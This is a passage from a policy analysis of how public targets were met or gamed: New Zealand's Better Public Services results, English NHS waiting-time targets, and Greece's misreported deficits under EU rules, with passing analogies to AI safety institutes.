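The government replaced three targets with ones it considered harder, because agencies were ahead of schedule. In 2014 it raised the planned reduction in youth crime from 5 to 25 per cent. Yet the Ministry of Social Development's *Better Public Services* reports that youth crime was already 30.1 per cent lower by March of that year. Three years later the reduction was 31 per cent, so the new target required almost no further reduction.

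The change to the welfare target was much more demanding. The original aim was to reduce the number of people who had received an unemployment benefit for over a year from 78,000 to 55,000. The ministry then developed a forecasting model that could identify people likely to need long-term support. Under the old target, staff focused on people who had already been on the benefit for a long time, so ministers dropped it, although they would probably have met it. They adopted two new targets, which were to reduce the projected future cost of benefits by $13 billion and to cut the number of working-age people on any main benefit from 295,000 to 220,000 by June 2018.

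By June 2017 the projected saving was $5.2 billion and the number was still 276,041, only 3,765 lower than a year earlier. It would have had to fall by another 56,000 in the next year. If ministers had cared only about a good headline, they would probably have kept the old target.

The government raised its target for the share of 25- to 34-year-olds with advanced qualifications from 55 to 60 per cent. The share had grown from about 52 per cent in 2011 to 56 per cent in 2016, but the education ministry told Te Puni Kōkiri that the net increase came from skilled immigration. This was not cheating, because the agencies had planned to use immigration policy, but it makes the figure a poor measure of whether New Zealand was educating its own people better.

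### Whether the programme caused the improvements

New Zealand applied the programme to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. Scott and Boyd instead try to rule out other explanations. Their best evidence is that the measures improved faster than their past trends. They had earlier data for eight of the ten problems. This makes it unlikely that all the improvements would have happened anyway, but it cannot separate the effects of public targets, frequent reports, ministers' attention and shared responsibility, which were introduced together and alongside other policies. In October 2016 the ministers English and Bennett (2016), in *Social Investment lifting Better Public Services Results*, linked the improvements to early intervention and a "Social Investment approach".

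Equal responsibility is a particularly weak explanation for the improvement because the commissioner adopted it only between 2014 and 2016. By 2015, immunisation had already reached 92.9 per cent and the share of 18-year-olds with the school qualification had reached 83.3 per cent. Most of the improvement in both therefore occurred while the commissioner was still relying on lead chief executives or appraising individual behaviour. Rheumatic fever and child abuse got worse in 2016, but one year is too little evidence to blame equal responsibility.

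Scott and Boyd also rule out extra money as an explanation because, they say, the government provided none. But Te Puni Kōkiri reports that the government invested $65 million in reducing rheumatic fever, through a programme that began in 2011 and expanded after the target was set. Money may therefore have contributed to that result, as it probably did to conflict prevention in Britain.

The evaluators were also not independent, because their employer, the State Services Commission, helped to run the scheme. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, describes Scott as head of a research programme at the commission and Boyd as an analyst there who had been involved in the Results Programme. One of their four evaluations looked for common features in 89 case studies from the commission's website, but agencies had submitted these as success stories, so they cannot show whether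 failed projects had the same features. To their credit, Scott and Boyd discuss the programme's setbacks openly and accept that a definite attribution may be impossible.

### Signs of gaming

Scott and Boyd found no evidence of systematic gaming, but they concede that agencies could have gamed two measures. Police could reduce recorded crime by dealing with minor offences informally. Agencies could reduce reoffending by concentrating on minor offenders, who are easier to help, and neglecting those who do more harm.

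The youth crime target was especially open to the first kind of gaming because it counted court appearances. According to Te Puni Kōkiri, police were dealing with 83 per cent of youth offending through alternative procedures. Keeping a young person out of court may be good policy, but it lowers the measured rate even if the number of offences stays the same.

New Zealand newspapers reported in 2014 that police in part of south Auckland had recoded hundreds of burglaries as less serious matters between 2009 and 2012. Most of this happened before the government set its crime target, so the target cannot have caused it. But it shows that staff could change the statistics when under pressure to show less crime.

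The measure of child abuse also depended on official judgement. It counted cases that a social worker had confirmed, and the ministry that investigated suspected abuse also led the work on the target until 2017. Scott and Boyd argue that greater attention to abuse would increase reporting and so make the figures look worse. That is plausible, but the ministry still had a conflict of interest.

Critics could also reasonably suspect that the school qualification had become easier to get. The share of 18-year-olds with the qualification rose from 77.2 per cent in 2012 to 83.3 per cent in 2015. But average scores for New Zealand's 15-year-olds in the OECD's international tests of reading, mathematics and science fell between 2009 and 2012, and those two groups turned 18 in about 2012 and 2015.

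There is also an innocent explanation, that pupils may have gained useful skills after the age of 15 that the international tests do not measure. More than 270 schools used new data to identify 7,400 pupils at risk of dropping out and gave them extra help, and use of a programme of trade courses grew tenfold. To settle the matter, someone would have to give the same independent test to 18-year-olds in different years.

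The government's stated aim was participation in quality early childhood education, but an education official told Te Puni Kōkiri that the enrolment target had no quality component. Scott and Boyd find it hard to imagine how anyone could manipulate enrolment, but an agency could meet the target by enrolling children in poor-quality nurseries, without falsifying any records.

Te Puni Kōkiri's figures are also evidence against a common form of gaming, helping the easiest cases first. Immunisation among Māori babies rose from 75.1 per cent in 2012 to 91.6 per cent in 2016, and the gap with the whole population shrank from 9.3 percentage points to 1.9. Agencies seeking quick gains with the least effort would probably have left that gap as it was. The gap in school qualifications narrowed less, from 17.2 points to 12.2. The commission's regular reports did not show most of these differences, so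 readers could not tell from them who was benefiting.

### The targets since 2024

Scott and Boyd believed that public promises had made the programme hard to abandon. But the Department of Internal Affairs' archived page *Measuring Agency Results* records an announcement in January 2018, after a change of government, that the programme would not continue in the same form.

In April 2024, a later government announced nine new targets for health, crime, employment, education, emergency housing and greenhouse gas emissions, to be met by 2030. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a lead minister and a lead chief executive are responsible for each target, "in partnership" with others where appropriate. The lead agency writes a plan that includes what other agencies should contribute, and reports every quarter. This resembles the 2012 arrangement, which New Zealand had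 replaced with equal responsibility because it weakened the other chief executives' commitment.

By the third quarter of 2025, the government had met its targets for emergency housing and victims of violent crime, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Four govt targets still at risk of not being met*. Officials rated the targets for employment and pupils' attainment as at risk. The government wanted 50,000 fewer people on the main unemployment benefit, but the number of recipients had risen to 223,500.

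According to the New Zealand Government's *Health targets* (2026), 72.6 per cent of patients were waiting less than four months for planned treatment by the second quarter of 2026, up from 63.9 per cent a year earlier. At that pace the government would reach its 95 per cent target before 2030, though emergency departments were improving much more slowly.

The agencies responsible for the targets still rate their own progress. An agency can rate a target "feasible" even when it is behind schedule and faces major risks, provided the agency believes it can resolve them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says that ministers and chief executives are accountable for delivery, but in its description of the system it does not mention any penalty for a partner agency that fails to contribute.

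## Waiting-time targets in British hospitals

British departments lost little by missing a joint target, and New Zealand's officials seem to have cared more about their goals than their bonuses. English hospitals in the early 2000s faced much harsher conditions. The government measured them all in the same way, published the results and put managers' jobs at risk. Reported waits fell sharply. Inspectors, auditors and economists then examined the figures, so there is better evidence than in the earlier cases of how much of the fall was real and how much was gaming.

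The National Health Service (NHS) pays for care from taxes and offers most of it free, so patients queue for it. Local bodies called trusts run its hospitals and ambulances. Shorter waits had been one of Labour's five pledges in the 1997 election, and in 2000 the government announced that by March 2001 nobody in England should wait more than 18 months for planned hospital treatment. It would then lower the limit in steps to six months by December 2005. Emergency departments had four hours to treat, admit or discharge a patient. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, a target dating from 1996 that some trusts had never come near.

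*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the annual rating of zero to three stars that every trust received from 2001 to 2005. The rating summarised about 50 measures, but a few key targets counted most. Managers of successful hospitals gained more freedom and could keep certain surpluses, while managers of poorly performing ones could lose their jobs. Critics called the regime "targets and terror". According to Kelman's *Central Government and Frontline Performance Improvement*, the prime minister also set up a Delivery Unit in 2001 to pursue his priorities, partly because departments had often not taken their Public Service Agreements seriously enough.

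### What outside checks found

The official results were impressive. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared them with whatever outside checks they could find. The table shows the main comparisons.

| Service | Improvement in official figures | Result of outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | Patients who stayed over four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | In 2004–05, 77% of patients surveyed said they had stayed under four hours, while the official figure was 96% |
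| Ambulances | The worst trusts reached 40% of life-threatening calls in time in 1999–2000 and nearly 70% in 2002–03 | Inspectors found that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times |
| Planned treatment | By March 2003 virtually nobody had waited over a year | In spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, auditors found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three |

Patients may misremember how long they waited, but if they do so to the same extent each year, the change in their answers is still informative. The share who reported a stay of under four hours rose by 8 points in two years, from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent in 2004–05. The official share rose by about 19 points between 2002 and 2004–05. The periods don't match exactly, but patients seem to have noticed a real improvement, though one a good deal smaller than the official figures showed.

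The ambulance inspectors detected the alterations from the pattern of recorded times. Suppose an ambulance service receives 1,000 life-threatening calls. It reaches 720 within eight minutes and another 60 between eight and nine minutes, so it misses the 75 per cent target. If staff record 30 of those 60 as arriving just before eight minutes, the official share rises from 72 to 75 per cent and the service passes. The average response time improves by only about a second, even in the false records.

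A graph of all the response times would expose the false entries. The number of calls should decline gradually with each further minute, for instance from 70 between seven and eight minutes to 60 in the next minute and 50 in the one after. If staff falsely recorded 30 of those 60 responses as taking just under eight minutes, the numbers would be 100, 30 and 50. Some English trusts' records had such a spike just under eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had recorded slower responses as meeting the target.

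A cluster just below a limit is weaker evidence of gaming in an emergency department, because staff who see the deadline coming can meet it by finishing a patient's treatment or finding a bed. Researchers found a peak at four hours too, though a much less pronounced one than in the ambulance records. The King's Fund, a health think tank, cites a 2009 analysis in which 66 per cent of patients who left in the last ten minutes before the limit were apparently admitted to a ward, compared with 21 per cent of all patients. If so, many of the patients in the peak needed a bed and got one just in time. Waiting times alone don't show whether the right ward had room for them or the hospital put them wherever it could to meet the target.

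### Kinds of gaming

Bevan and Hood compared the English regime with the production targets of Soviet factories, where three problems were widespread. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so factory directors had reason not to exceed the plan by much (the ratchet effect). Those doing better than a common standard could let their performance slip towards it (the threshold effect). Managers met targets by neglecting whatever the planners did not measure, usually quality (output distortion).

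Most of their English evidence concerns output distortion. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new calls. To meet a 12-hour target for moving emergency patients to a hospital bed, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, so many practices refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead.

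Trusts could also exploit definitions. The share of emergency calls that they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and they started timing at different points. Two trusts with the same score could therefore have provided very different services. A similar problem arose when AI safety institutes ran the same benchmark with different instructions.

The most serious documented harm occurred at the eye clinic of a large hospital. The hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Because the hospital saw every new patient on time, it had no need to falsify records, and an audit of the waiting-time figures would have found nothing wrong.

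Bevan and Hood estimate from such checks that a "significant minority" of trusts gamed their targets, between 7 and 33 per cent depending on the study. They also think the star ratings made gaming more common, because honest managers learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage. This second claim is plausible but has less support, because the checks covered different services with different methods and so can't show a trend. Some of the gaming also began before the ratings. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and that three of them had done so for about three years or more.

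### England and Scotland

Comparing England with Scotland helps show whether the targets shortened waits. The two had largely the same health policy until 1999, when devolution gave Scotland control of its own health service. Scotland kept a guarantee of treatment within 12 months, but it did not publish each hospital's results or threaten managers over them.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares the change in waiting times in England between 1997–99 and 2000–04 with the change in Scotland. It estimates that the English policy cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days.

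These figures depend heavily on the comparison with Scotland. According to the model's estimates, the average English wait fell by only about four and a half days, while the Scottish average rose by about eight. Attributing the whole difference to the policy assumes that English waits would otherwise have risen too. This assumption is reasonable because, as Propper and colleagues point out, waits in Wales and Northern Ireland, which also had no such regime, followed a similar course to Scotland's.

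A second difficulty is that hospitals had a reason to manipulate England's official waiting lists. An earlier paper, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), also used the records that hospitals made when they discharged patients. Neither the English nor the Scottish government used these records to judge waiting times, so managers had little reason to distort them. The official English lists showed a clearer downward trend than the discharge records, perhaps because of how they treated patients whose admission had been postponed. But both sources gave similar estimates of the policy's effect relative to Scotland. The share of patients waiting over six months fell by about a fifth, and the share waiting over a year by about 60 per cent.

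The Scottish lists had a larger flaw, because the published version left out patients with certain codes, such as those who had turned down an offered date or whose condition had low clinical priority. In December 2002 almost 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the published list covered fewer than 79,000 of them. Practically nobody on that list had waited over a year, but Scotland would have failed its own guarantee if the missing patients had been included. There may have been good medical reasons for the codes, but they show that a government can publish flattering figures even without threatening anyone.

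### Did other patients pay for the shorter waits?

Propper and colleagues looked for several kinds of harm. English hospitals treated 11 per cent more planned patients than expected from the comparison with Scotland, but did not discharge them sooner or admit fewer emergencies. The researchers found no clear sign that patients developed more complications while they waited. They could not tell whether very urgent cases waited longer, because the two countries had already begun to diverge before the policy.

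Deaths within 30 days of admission also fell in England relative to Scotland, including among heart attack patients, whose death rate fell by 2.1 percentage points from an average of about 16 per cent. This is odd for a policy on planned operations, since heart attack patients do not join those waiting lists. Other English policies probably explain part of the fall, and that possibility weakens every whole-country comparison of England and Scotland.

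A second test within England avoids some of this problem. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated within the next three months. Hospitals under more pressure had neither higher nor lower death rates, so the target probably had no effect on deaths large enough to detect in these data.

The study did find signs that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. Patients did not count towards the target if a hospital suspended them as not ready for treatment or removed them from the list. For each additional percentage point of pressure, hospitals treated nearly 1 per cent more patients, but suspensions rose by about 2 per cent and removals by nearly 3 per cent. In an average hospital, that meant about 40 more admissions and somewhat over 20 more suspensions and removals in three months. Some of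 those suspensions and removals were presumably legitimate, since a hospital under pressure has good reason to check who on its list still needs an operation.

Propper and colleagues think this was mostly better list management, or happened on too small a scale to affect health overall. They concede that their measures cover only treated patients. Someone removed from a list by mistake might never have had the operation, and would then be missing from the figures on complications and deaths after treatment.

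### The four-hour target and deaths

The emergency target had prompted many predictions of harm. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested them with data from all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They looked for reduced effort on work without a target and for figures that made the service look better than it was. Waiting times fell dramatically, and they found no evidence of any of the predicted harms.

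Later work suggests that the target may even have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, compared the actual pattern of departures, which clusters at four hours, with the pattern they would expect without a deadline. They estimated that the policy shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes. Doctors also gave more treatment and admitted more people to wards, and mortality was 14 per cent lower.

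The extra admissions might look like gaming, since moving someone to a ward ends their measured wait. They could also have saved lives, if doctors would otherwise have sent seriously ill people home. The three economists tried to separate the effects of shorter waits and extra admissions by comparing groups of patients. They report on VoxEU that mortality fell more in groups whose waits fell more, but not in groups with more additional admissions. They think the shorter waits reduced mortality, though they acknowledge that this part of their evidence does not establish cause.

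Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports on a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one additional death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours, or about 1.2 deaths per 100. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used this result to oppose NHS England's plan to abolish the four-hour target. The result only partly supports his case, because the study compared patients who waited longer with patients who waited less and did not examine how the target affected waits. Some of the additional deaths may also reflect other failings at hospitals where patients wait that long.

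Evidence from Australia is less supportive. The country adopted a four-hour rule in stages from 2009, and research on 16 hospitals found less crowding but did not clearly establish whether deaths changed, according to Open Forum.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The altered response times came from ambulance trusts, which Propper and colleagues and Kelman and Friedman did not study. The cases of lost eyesight came from one clinic in one hospital. Twenty-five people going blind would not affect a national death rate, and a researcher with national data would have had to know about follow-up appointments in eye clinics to look for such cases.

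The different methods also tend to lead to different answers. Inspectors and auditors look for misconduct and report the trusts where they find it, so their findings make gaming look typical. Economists compare averages across whole countries or many hospitals, which hides localised harm. The averages are better evidence on whether the regime did more good than harm, while the inspections show what a future regime should guard against.

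In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), Bevan argued that care had really improved and that gaming had not cancelled out the benefits of targets. Judging by discharge records and later work on mortality, he was probably right about planned treatment and emergency departments. It is harder to say for ambulances, because the false entries affected the response times used as evidence of improvement.

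### When gaming is likely

Strong sanctions gave English managers a motive to distort their figures, but the nine trusts with adjusted lists and the incomplete Scottish figures suggest that distortion can occur without them. Responses to sanctions also vary. New Zealand introduced a national time target for emergency departments in 2009, and researchers who studied four health organisations there over six years found that gaming varied between them and over time, although all four had the same target. The choices of local managers and staff evidently mattered too.

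Trusts could game the targets more directly because they supplied many of the figures that decided their own ratings. Ambulance staff could change a result by altering a time by a few seconds, and with a sharp cut-off, such small changes could decide whether a service met its target. If officials had judged ambulance services on their average response time, the 30 false entries in the earlier example would have lowered the average by one second instead of producing a pass. But a service could also improve its average by reaching easy calls faster while a few patients waited much longer.

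England's limits on waits for planned treatment avoided two common problems with targets. The government announced the whole series of limits in advance, so a hospital's good performance did not lead to a harder target. The limit also kept falling, so a hospital that left patients waiting just under 12 months would soon have had to treat them within nine. Propper and colleagues found no cluster of waits just below the limit. They suggest that the long notice encouraged hospitals to reorganise their work instead of looking for a quick fix, and that extra money made this easier.

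Weak auditing allowed gaming to continue. Nobody systematically checked the figures behind the star ratings, and much of the evidence of gaming emerged by chance. Of the nine trusts with adjusted waiting lists, five were exposed only after pressure from outsiders. Bevan and Hood suspect that the central government preferred not to look for gaming. Ministers had promised shorter waits, so a false improvement helped them as well as the hospital that reported it. Soviet officials who supervised factories also depended on the factories' output figures, and they tolerated or even encouraged false reporting. Partners who share a target have a similar reason not to expose each other's gaming.

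Bevan and Hood proposed an independent body to check performance data, more in-person inspections and some unpredictability in what inspectors measured. They compared this last idea to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. Random checks on a known target would have made the extra staff and cancelled operations less useful, because hospitals could not have known which week counted. Such checks would also meet much of the objection a manager could reasonably make to losing a job over a measure announced afterwards.

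When Bevan and Hood wrote, the NHS was moving to a system of assessment that relied more on trusts' judgements of themselves and on existing data, and less on visits. Responsibility for auditing the data passed from the Audit Commission to the Healthcare Commission, which had no staff inside the trusts.

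## The European Union's common deficit limit

Members of the European Union report their own deficits, the amount by which government spending exceeds revenue, much as countries rate their own readiness for epidemics. English hospitals also supplied many of the figures that decided their ratings, but the government could send in auditors and dismiss managers, whereas nobody can dismiss a sovereign state. The members' finance ministers judge the results together in the Council of the European Union, where every country that might one day face a penalty has a vote.

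The EU's treaties require members to avoid excessive deficits. A government's deficit is the amount by which its spending exceeds its revenue in a year. The limit is 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. The limit on total government debt is 60 per cent of GDP.

The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) explains that twice a year, each country sends Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, its deficits for the past four years and a forecast for the current one. Eurostat checks only the past figures, to see whether they follow common accounting rules, and it can publish them with a reservation if it has doubts.

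A breach starts a slow procedure in which the Commission recommends each step and the ministers decide. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 16 February 2010 giving notice to Greece* (2010) records the procedure against Greece. In April 2009 the ministers decided that the Greek deficit was excessive and told Greece to correct it by 2010. In December they found that Greece had taken no effective action. In February 2010 they gave it formal notice, with a ceiling in euros for each year and a list of measures such as a pay freeze and higher fuel duty. The next step can be a fine if the country uses the euro. The notice also moved the deadline to 2012, and by November the Greek government was aiming for 2014.

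### The Greek figures

Every revision raised the reported Greek deficit for 2009. The table combines figures from the Commission and the Council with later ones from ForexLive (2010) and City AM's *Greece’s 2009 deficit is revised up for third time*.

| Date | Deficit for 2009, per cent of GDP | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2009 | 3.7 | Greek government's target |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | New Greek government's forecast |
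| January 2010 | About 12.7 | Greek government's estimate |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | First official figure for the completed year |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Revised official figure |

In April 2010 Eurostat (2010) published the 13.6 per cent figure with a reservation and expected a further revision of 0.3 to 0.5 points. The actual revision was 1.8 points.

The jump in Greece's deficit figure from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent caused the most outrage, but it is poor evidence of false reporting because both numbers were forecasts. The Commission attributed the jump to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions. Some of the increase was real spending. For example, an opinion from the Council of the European Union (2010) found that the public wage bill had exceeded the earlier target by about 0.7 per cent of GDP.

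The figures for 2008 are better evidence, since that year was over before Greece reported on it. In April 2009 Greece put the 2008 deficit at 5.0 per cent of GDP. On 2 October it reported 5.6 per cent, and on 21 October, under a newly elected government, 7.7 per cent. The two revisions added €6.3 billion to the reported deficit.

The Commission classified several of the errors as deliberate. The General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry, had reported €45 million of accrued interest although its own debt division had calculated €495 million. It had also counted as revenue €300 million that moved between government accounts and €210 million from cancelled swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of payments for another. Together, these three errors hid €960 million of the deficit, about 15 per cent of the revision. The national statistical service left out about €1 billion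 of unpaid hospital bills that its own survey had found over several years.

The largest item in the revision, about 40 per cent of the total, was another €2.5 billion of hospital debts that Greece added to the 2008 deficit on 21 October. The finance ministry had ordered the addition over the statistical service's objections and without evidence that the debts belonged to that year. The Commission considered this a methodological mistake, but a new government also has an obvious reason to put old bills in its predecessor's last full year, so a higher deficit figure is not necessarily honest.

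The head of the statistical service complained to Eurostat of political interference several times that week. By his account, the accounting office first gave him figures that implied a deficit of 6.7 per cent. He was then told to wait until the office had met the minister, and finally to send the new figures regardless of his objections.

Greece's deficit figures had undergone similar revisions five years earlier. In March 2004 it reported deficits of 2.0, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.7 per cent for the years 2000 to 2003, all within the limit. By September the figures had been revised to 4.1, 3.7, 3.7 and 4.6 per cent, all above it. Unrecorded military equipment was the largest cause of the revisions for the first three years.

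Eurostat then watched Greece more closely than any other member, with ten visits and five reservations between 2004 and 2009. In 2008 its questions raised the reported deficit for 2007 from 2.8 per cent, just inside the limit, to 3.5 per cent. But in April 2009 Eurostat accepted the 5.0 per cent figure for 2008. It had asked about the hospital debts, and Greece had sent official documents in which the health ministry certified the amounts.

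The Commission's January 2010 report blamed both weak statistical methods and the way Greece had divided responsibility. The finance ministry, the statistical service, the central bank and a payments authority all contributed to the figures. Officials passed on some numbers by telephone, with no written record, and it was often unclear who was responsible for them. This diffuse accountability within a single country left the figures open to political pressure. The Commission wanted each agency to certify its data with a signature and senior officials to take personal responsibility.

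The Commission treated all this as a Greek problem rather than a fault in the European system. It had an interest in that conclusion, since Eurostat had validated the false figures. But its own account points to a wider weakness, because EU law assumed that members would report in good faith and made no provision for fraud. After the 2004 revisions, the Commission had asked for routine inspection visits to every member and a general right to the information it needed. The members allowed such visits only where Eurostat saw substantial risks, and limited them to statistical matters. The governments under inspection had therefore decided how much Eurostat could inspect. Ten AI safety institutes with no common authority above them would also have to set the limits of their own inspection.

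### Signs of manipulation in other countries

Greece might have been exceptional, so researchers have looked for signs of manipulation across the EU. One possible sign is a gap between a government's deficit and the growth of its debt. If a government owes €100 billion at the start of a year and runs a deficit of €3 billion, it should owe about €103 billion at the end. If it owes €106 billion, economists call the other €3 billion a stock-flow adjustment.

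Creative accounting can produce such a gap. Suppose a government borrows €3 billion to keep a loss-making tram company going. Its debt rises however it records the payment, but the deficit grows by €3 billion only if it records a subsidy. A purchase of shares leaves the deficit unchanged because the government has exchanged money for an asset. Greece recorded payments to a company called Tram as share purchases until Eurostat's visit in November 2009 established that they should have counted towards the deficit.

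Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, used stock-flow adjustments to test a model of how governments evade fiscal rules. In the model, the amount of creative accounting depends on how it affects a government's reputation and how much harm obeying the rule honestly would do. They found that the EU's deficit rules had led governments to use these adjustments to hide deficits, especially the part that rises and falls with the economy. This fits the model, since cutting spending or raising taxes does the most harm in a recession.

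The method can't identify cheating in a particular country or year, because stock-flow adjustments also have legitimate causes. For instance, a government's debt grows if it has borrowed in a foreign currency that rises in value, or if it buys shares in a healthy company. The method can also miss simple concealment, because a hospital bill that a government leaves out of both its deficit and its debt creates no gap between them.

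The February 2010 notice to Greece took account of the gap between the deficit and the increase in debt. For 2010 it capped the deficit at €21.27 billion and the increase in debt at €21.76 billion, so Greece could add only about €0.5 billion to its debt through anything other than the deficit. Two limits on related quantities are harder to evade than one, provided that both figures are reported honestly.

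*Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2011) looked instead at the digits in the reported figures. In many natural collections of numbers, about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. According to Benford's law, the share that begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). One reason is that growing amounts keep a low first digit for longer. A sum has to double to get from €1 million to €2 million, but grow by only 11 per cent to get from €9 million to €10 million. Numbers that people invent often don't follow this pattern.

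Rauch and colleagues tested the economic data relevant to the deficit rules that EU members had reported to Eurostat against Benford's law. Among euro countries, Greece's data deviated most. Romania, Latvia and Belgium also stand out in a summary by the journalist Tim Harford, quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Benford’s Law and Greece*. Harford points out that the monthly returns reported by the fraudster Bernard Madoff passed the test.

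The follow-up *Deficit versus social statistics* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2014) compared deficit data with social security statistics, which governments have less reason to falsify. In all but one of the 27 members, the deficit data deviated more from Benford's law. The paper concluded that governments widely misreport their deficits and that Benford's law is good at detecting manipulation, but one comparison can't firmly establish both. The result would look the same if the digits of deficit data were unusual for some other reason, such as the size of the sums or the way accountants combine them.

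The test would also have missed one of the best-documented false figures in Greece's accounts. The accounting office reported €45 million of interest instead of €495 million, and both numbers begin with 4. Unusual digits are a reason to send an auditor, who then needs access to the books.

### Stronger audits and the prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

In January 2010 the Commission planned to seek audit powers for Eurostat, according to EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics*. Member states had refused to give Eurostat broader powers in 2005, but they agreed in the summer of 2010. Eurostat could now examine the accounts of the public bodies behind the figures, including local authorities and social security funds. In October Eurostat left Greece out of its half-yearly release. It visited the country, and in November Greece sent new figures.

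In 2011 the EU added fines for misreporting. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the Valencia region had failed to record health spending, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over the debts of the state of Salzburg. The Spanish case closely resembles that of the unrecorded Greek hospital bills. It suggests that the problem was not limited to Greece and that inspectors with access to the accounts can find it.

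The other part of the remedy was to make statistical offices independent of their governments. In August 2010 Andreas Georgiou, a statistics expert from the International Monetary Fund, became president of ELSTAT, Greece's new independent statistical authority. That November he sent Eurostat the figures that put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 per cent of GDP. Eurostat validated them, and the Eurogroup (2010), the finance ministers of the euro countries, declared the method fully in line with European standards. The Greek government had planned to cut the deficit to 8.1 per cent in 2010, but investingLive reported that the new estimate made this unlikely.

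Greek prosecutors charged Georgiou with violating his duty because he had not put the figures to a vote of ELSTAT's board. An Athens appeal court gave him a two-year suspended sentence in August 2017, as Agence Europe's *Former director of Greek statistical institute gets two-year suspended sentence* reports. A board might notice one person's mistake, but if its members can vote on a deficit, they can also bargain over it. Xafa points out in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT’s Andreas Georgiou continues* that the European code of practice gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for compiling and publishing its statistics.

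Georgiou also faced criminal and civil cases for "simple slander". Under Greek law this offence can cover true statements that damage someone's reputation, according to the American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021). A court gave him a one-year suspended sentence in 2016, which the supreme court later annulled. In the civil case, another court ordered him to pay damages and publish parts of its judgment as an apology. The supreme court annulled the civil appeal ruling in May 2023, according to Amstat News (2023).

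In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated Georgiou's right to a fair trial in the case over the missing vote. The Greek supreme court reopened that case and annulled the conviction in September 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) describes the preceding 15 years as persecution.

The Commission had asked in January 2010 for officials who would take personal responsibility for the figures, and Georgiou took it. Dennis Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance depends on people like him, but a named official is easy to attack when the figures are honest and unwelcome. The European institutions could validate Georgiou's work, but they could not stop a Greek prosecution. The head of an AI safety institute who published a damaging result about a leading national company would also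 have to rely mainly on protection within their own country.

Greece has kept some outside influence over who becomes president of ELSTAT, its national statistics agency. In 2026 an international committee of experts proposed the new president, although the finance minister made the appointment, Ypaithros reports.

### Whether the limit changed policy

EU members have a good reason to limit one another's deficits. In *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, his comments on von Hagen and Wolff's work, Vamvakidis argues that heavy borrowing by one country in a monetary union can contribute to inflation and higher interest rates for all the members. The government that borrows bears only part of this cost, so it will tend to borrow too much. The argument resembles the one for a common threshold for dangerous AI models.

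A limit can do this job only if it also applies to the powerful members. In November 2003 the Commission recommended stronger measures against France and Germany, which had both exceeded 3 per cent, but the finance ministers in the Council put the procedures on hold. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2004. The members reformed the rules in 2005 so that ministers would take fuller account of a country's economic situation. In February 2005 the Council gave Greece, a smaller economy, its first formal notice, a step that France and Germany, the two largest economies in the euro, had avoided. The cases were not identical, because Greece had also reported false figures.

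Smaller countries have benefited from leniency too. In 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action on their deficits, and then set both fines at zero. A year earlier they had fined Spain for the false figures from Valencia. Perhaps ministers find it easier to punish misreporting because someone is clearly responsible for it, whereas a deficit has many causes and a fine makes it larger.

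The limit covers every member, so it is hard to tell how much governments would have borrowed without it. The evidence of creative accounting shows that some of the apparent discipline was false, but it also suggests that the limit mattered to governments, which would otherwise have had little reason to hide their deficits. The limit probably restrained some borrowing, especially where real deficit cuts were easy, but in Greece it changed the reported figures far more than the budget.

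The common accounting rules had a clearer benefit. Because all members had agreed on how to record interest and swaps, Eurostat could show that Greece had misreported its own. The Commission maintained in 2010 that the system generally produced good data outside Greece. Rauch and colleagues' later results cast some doubt on this, but the digits alone are too weak as evidence to refute it.

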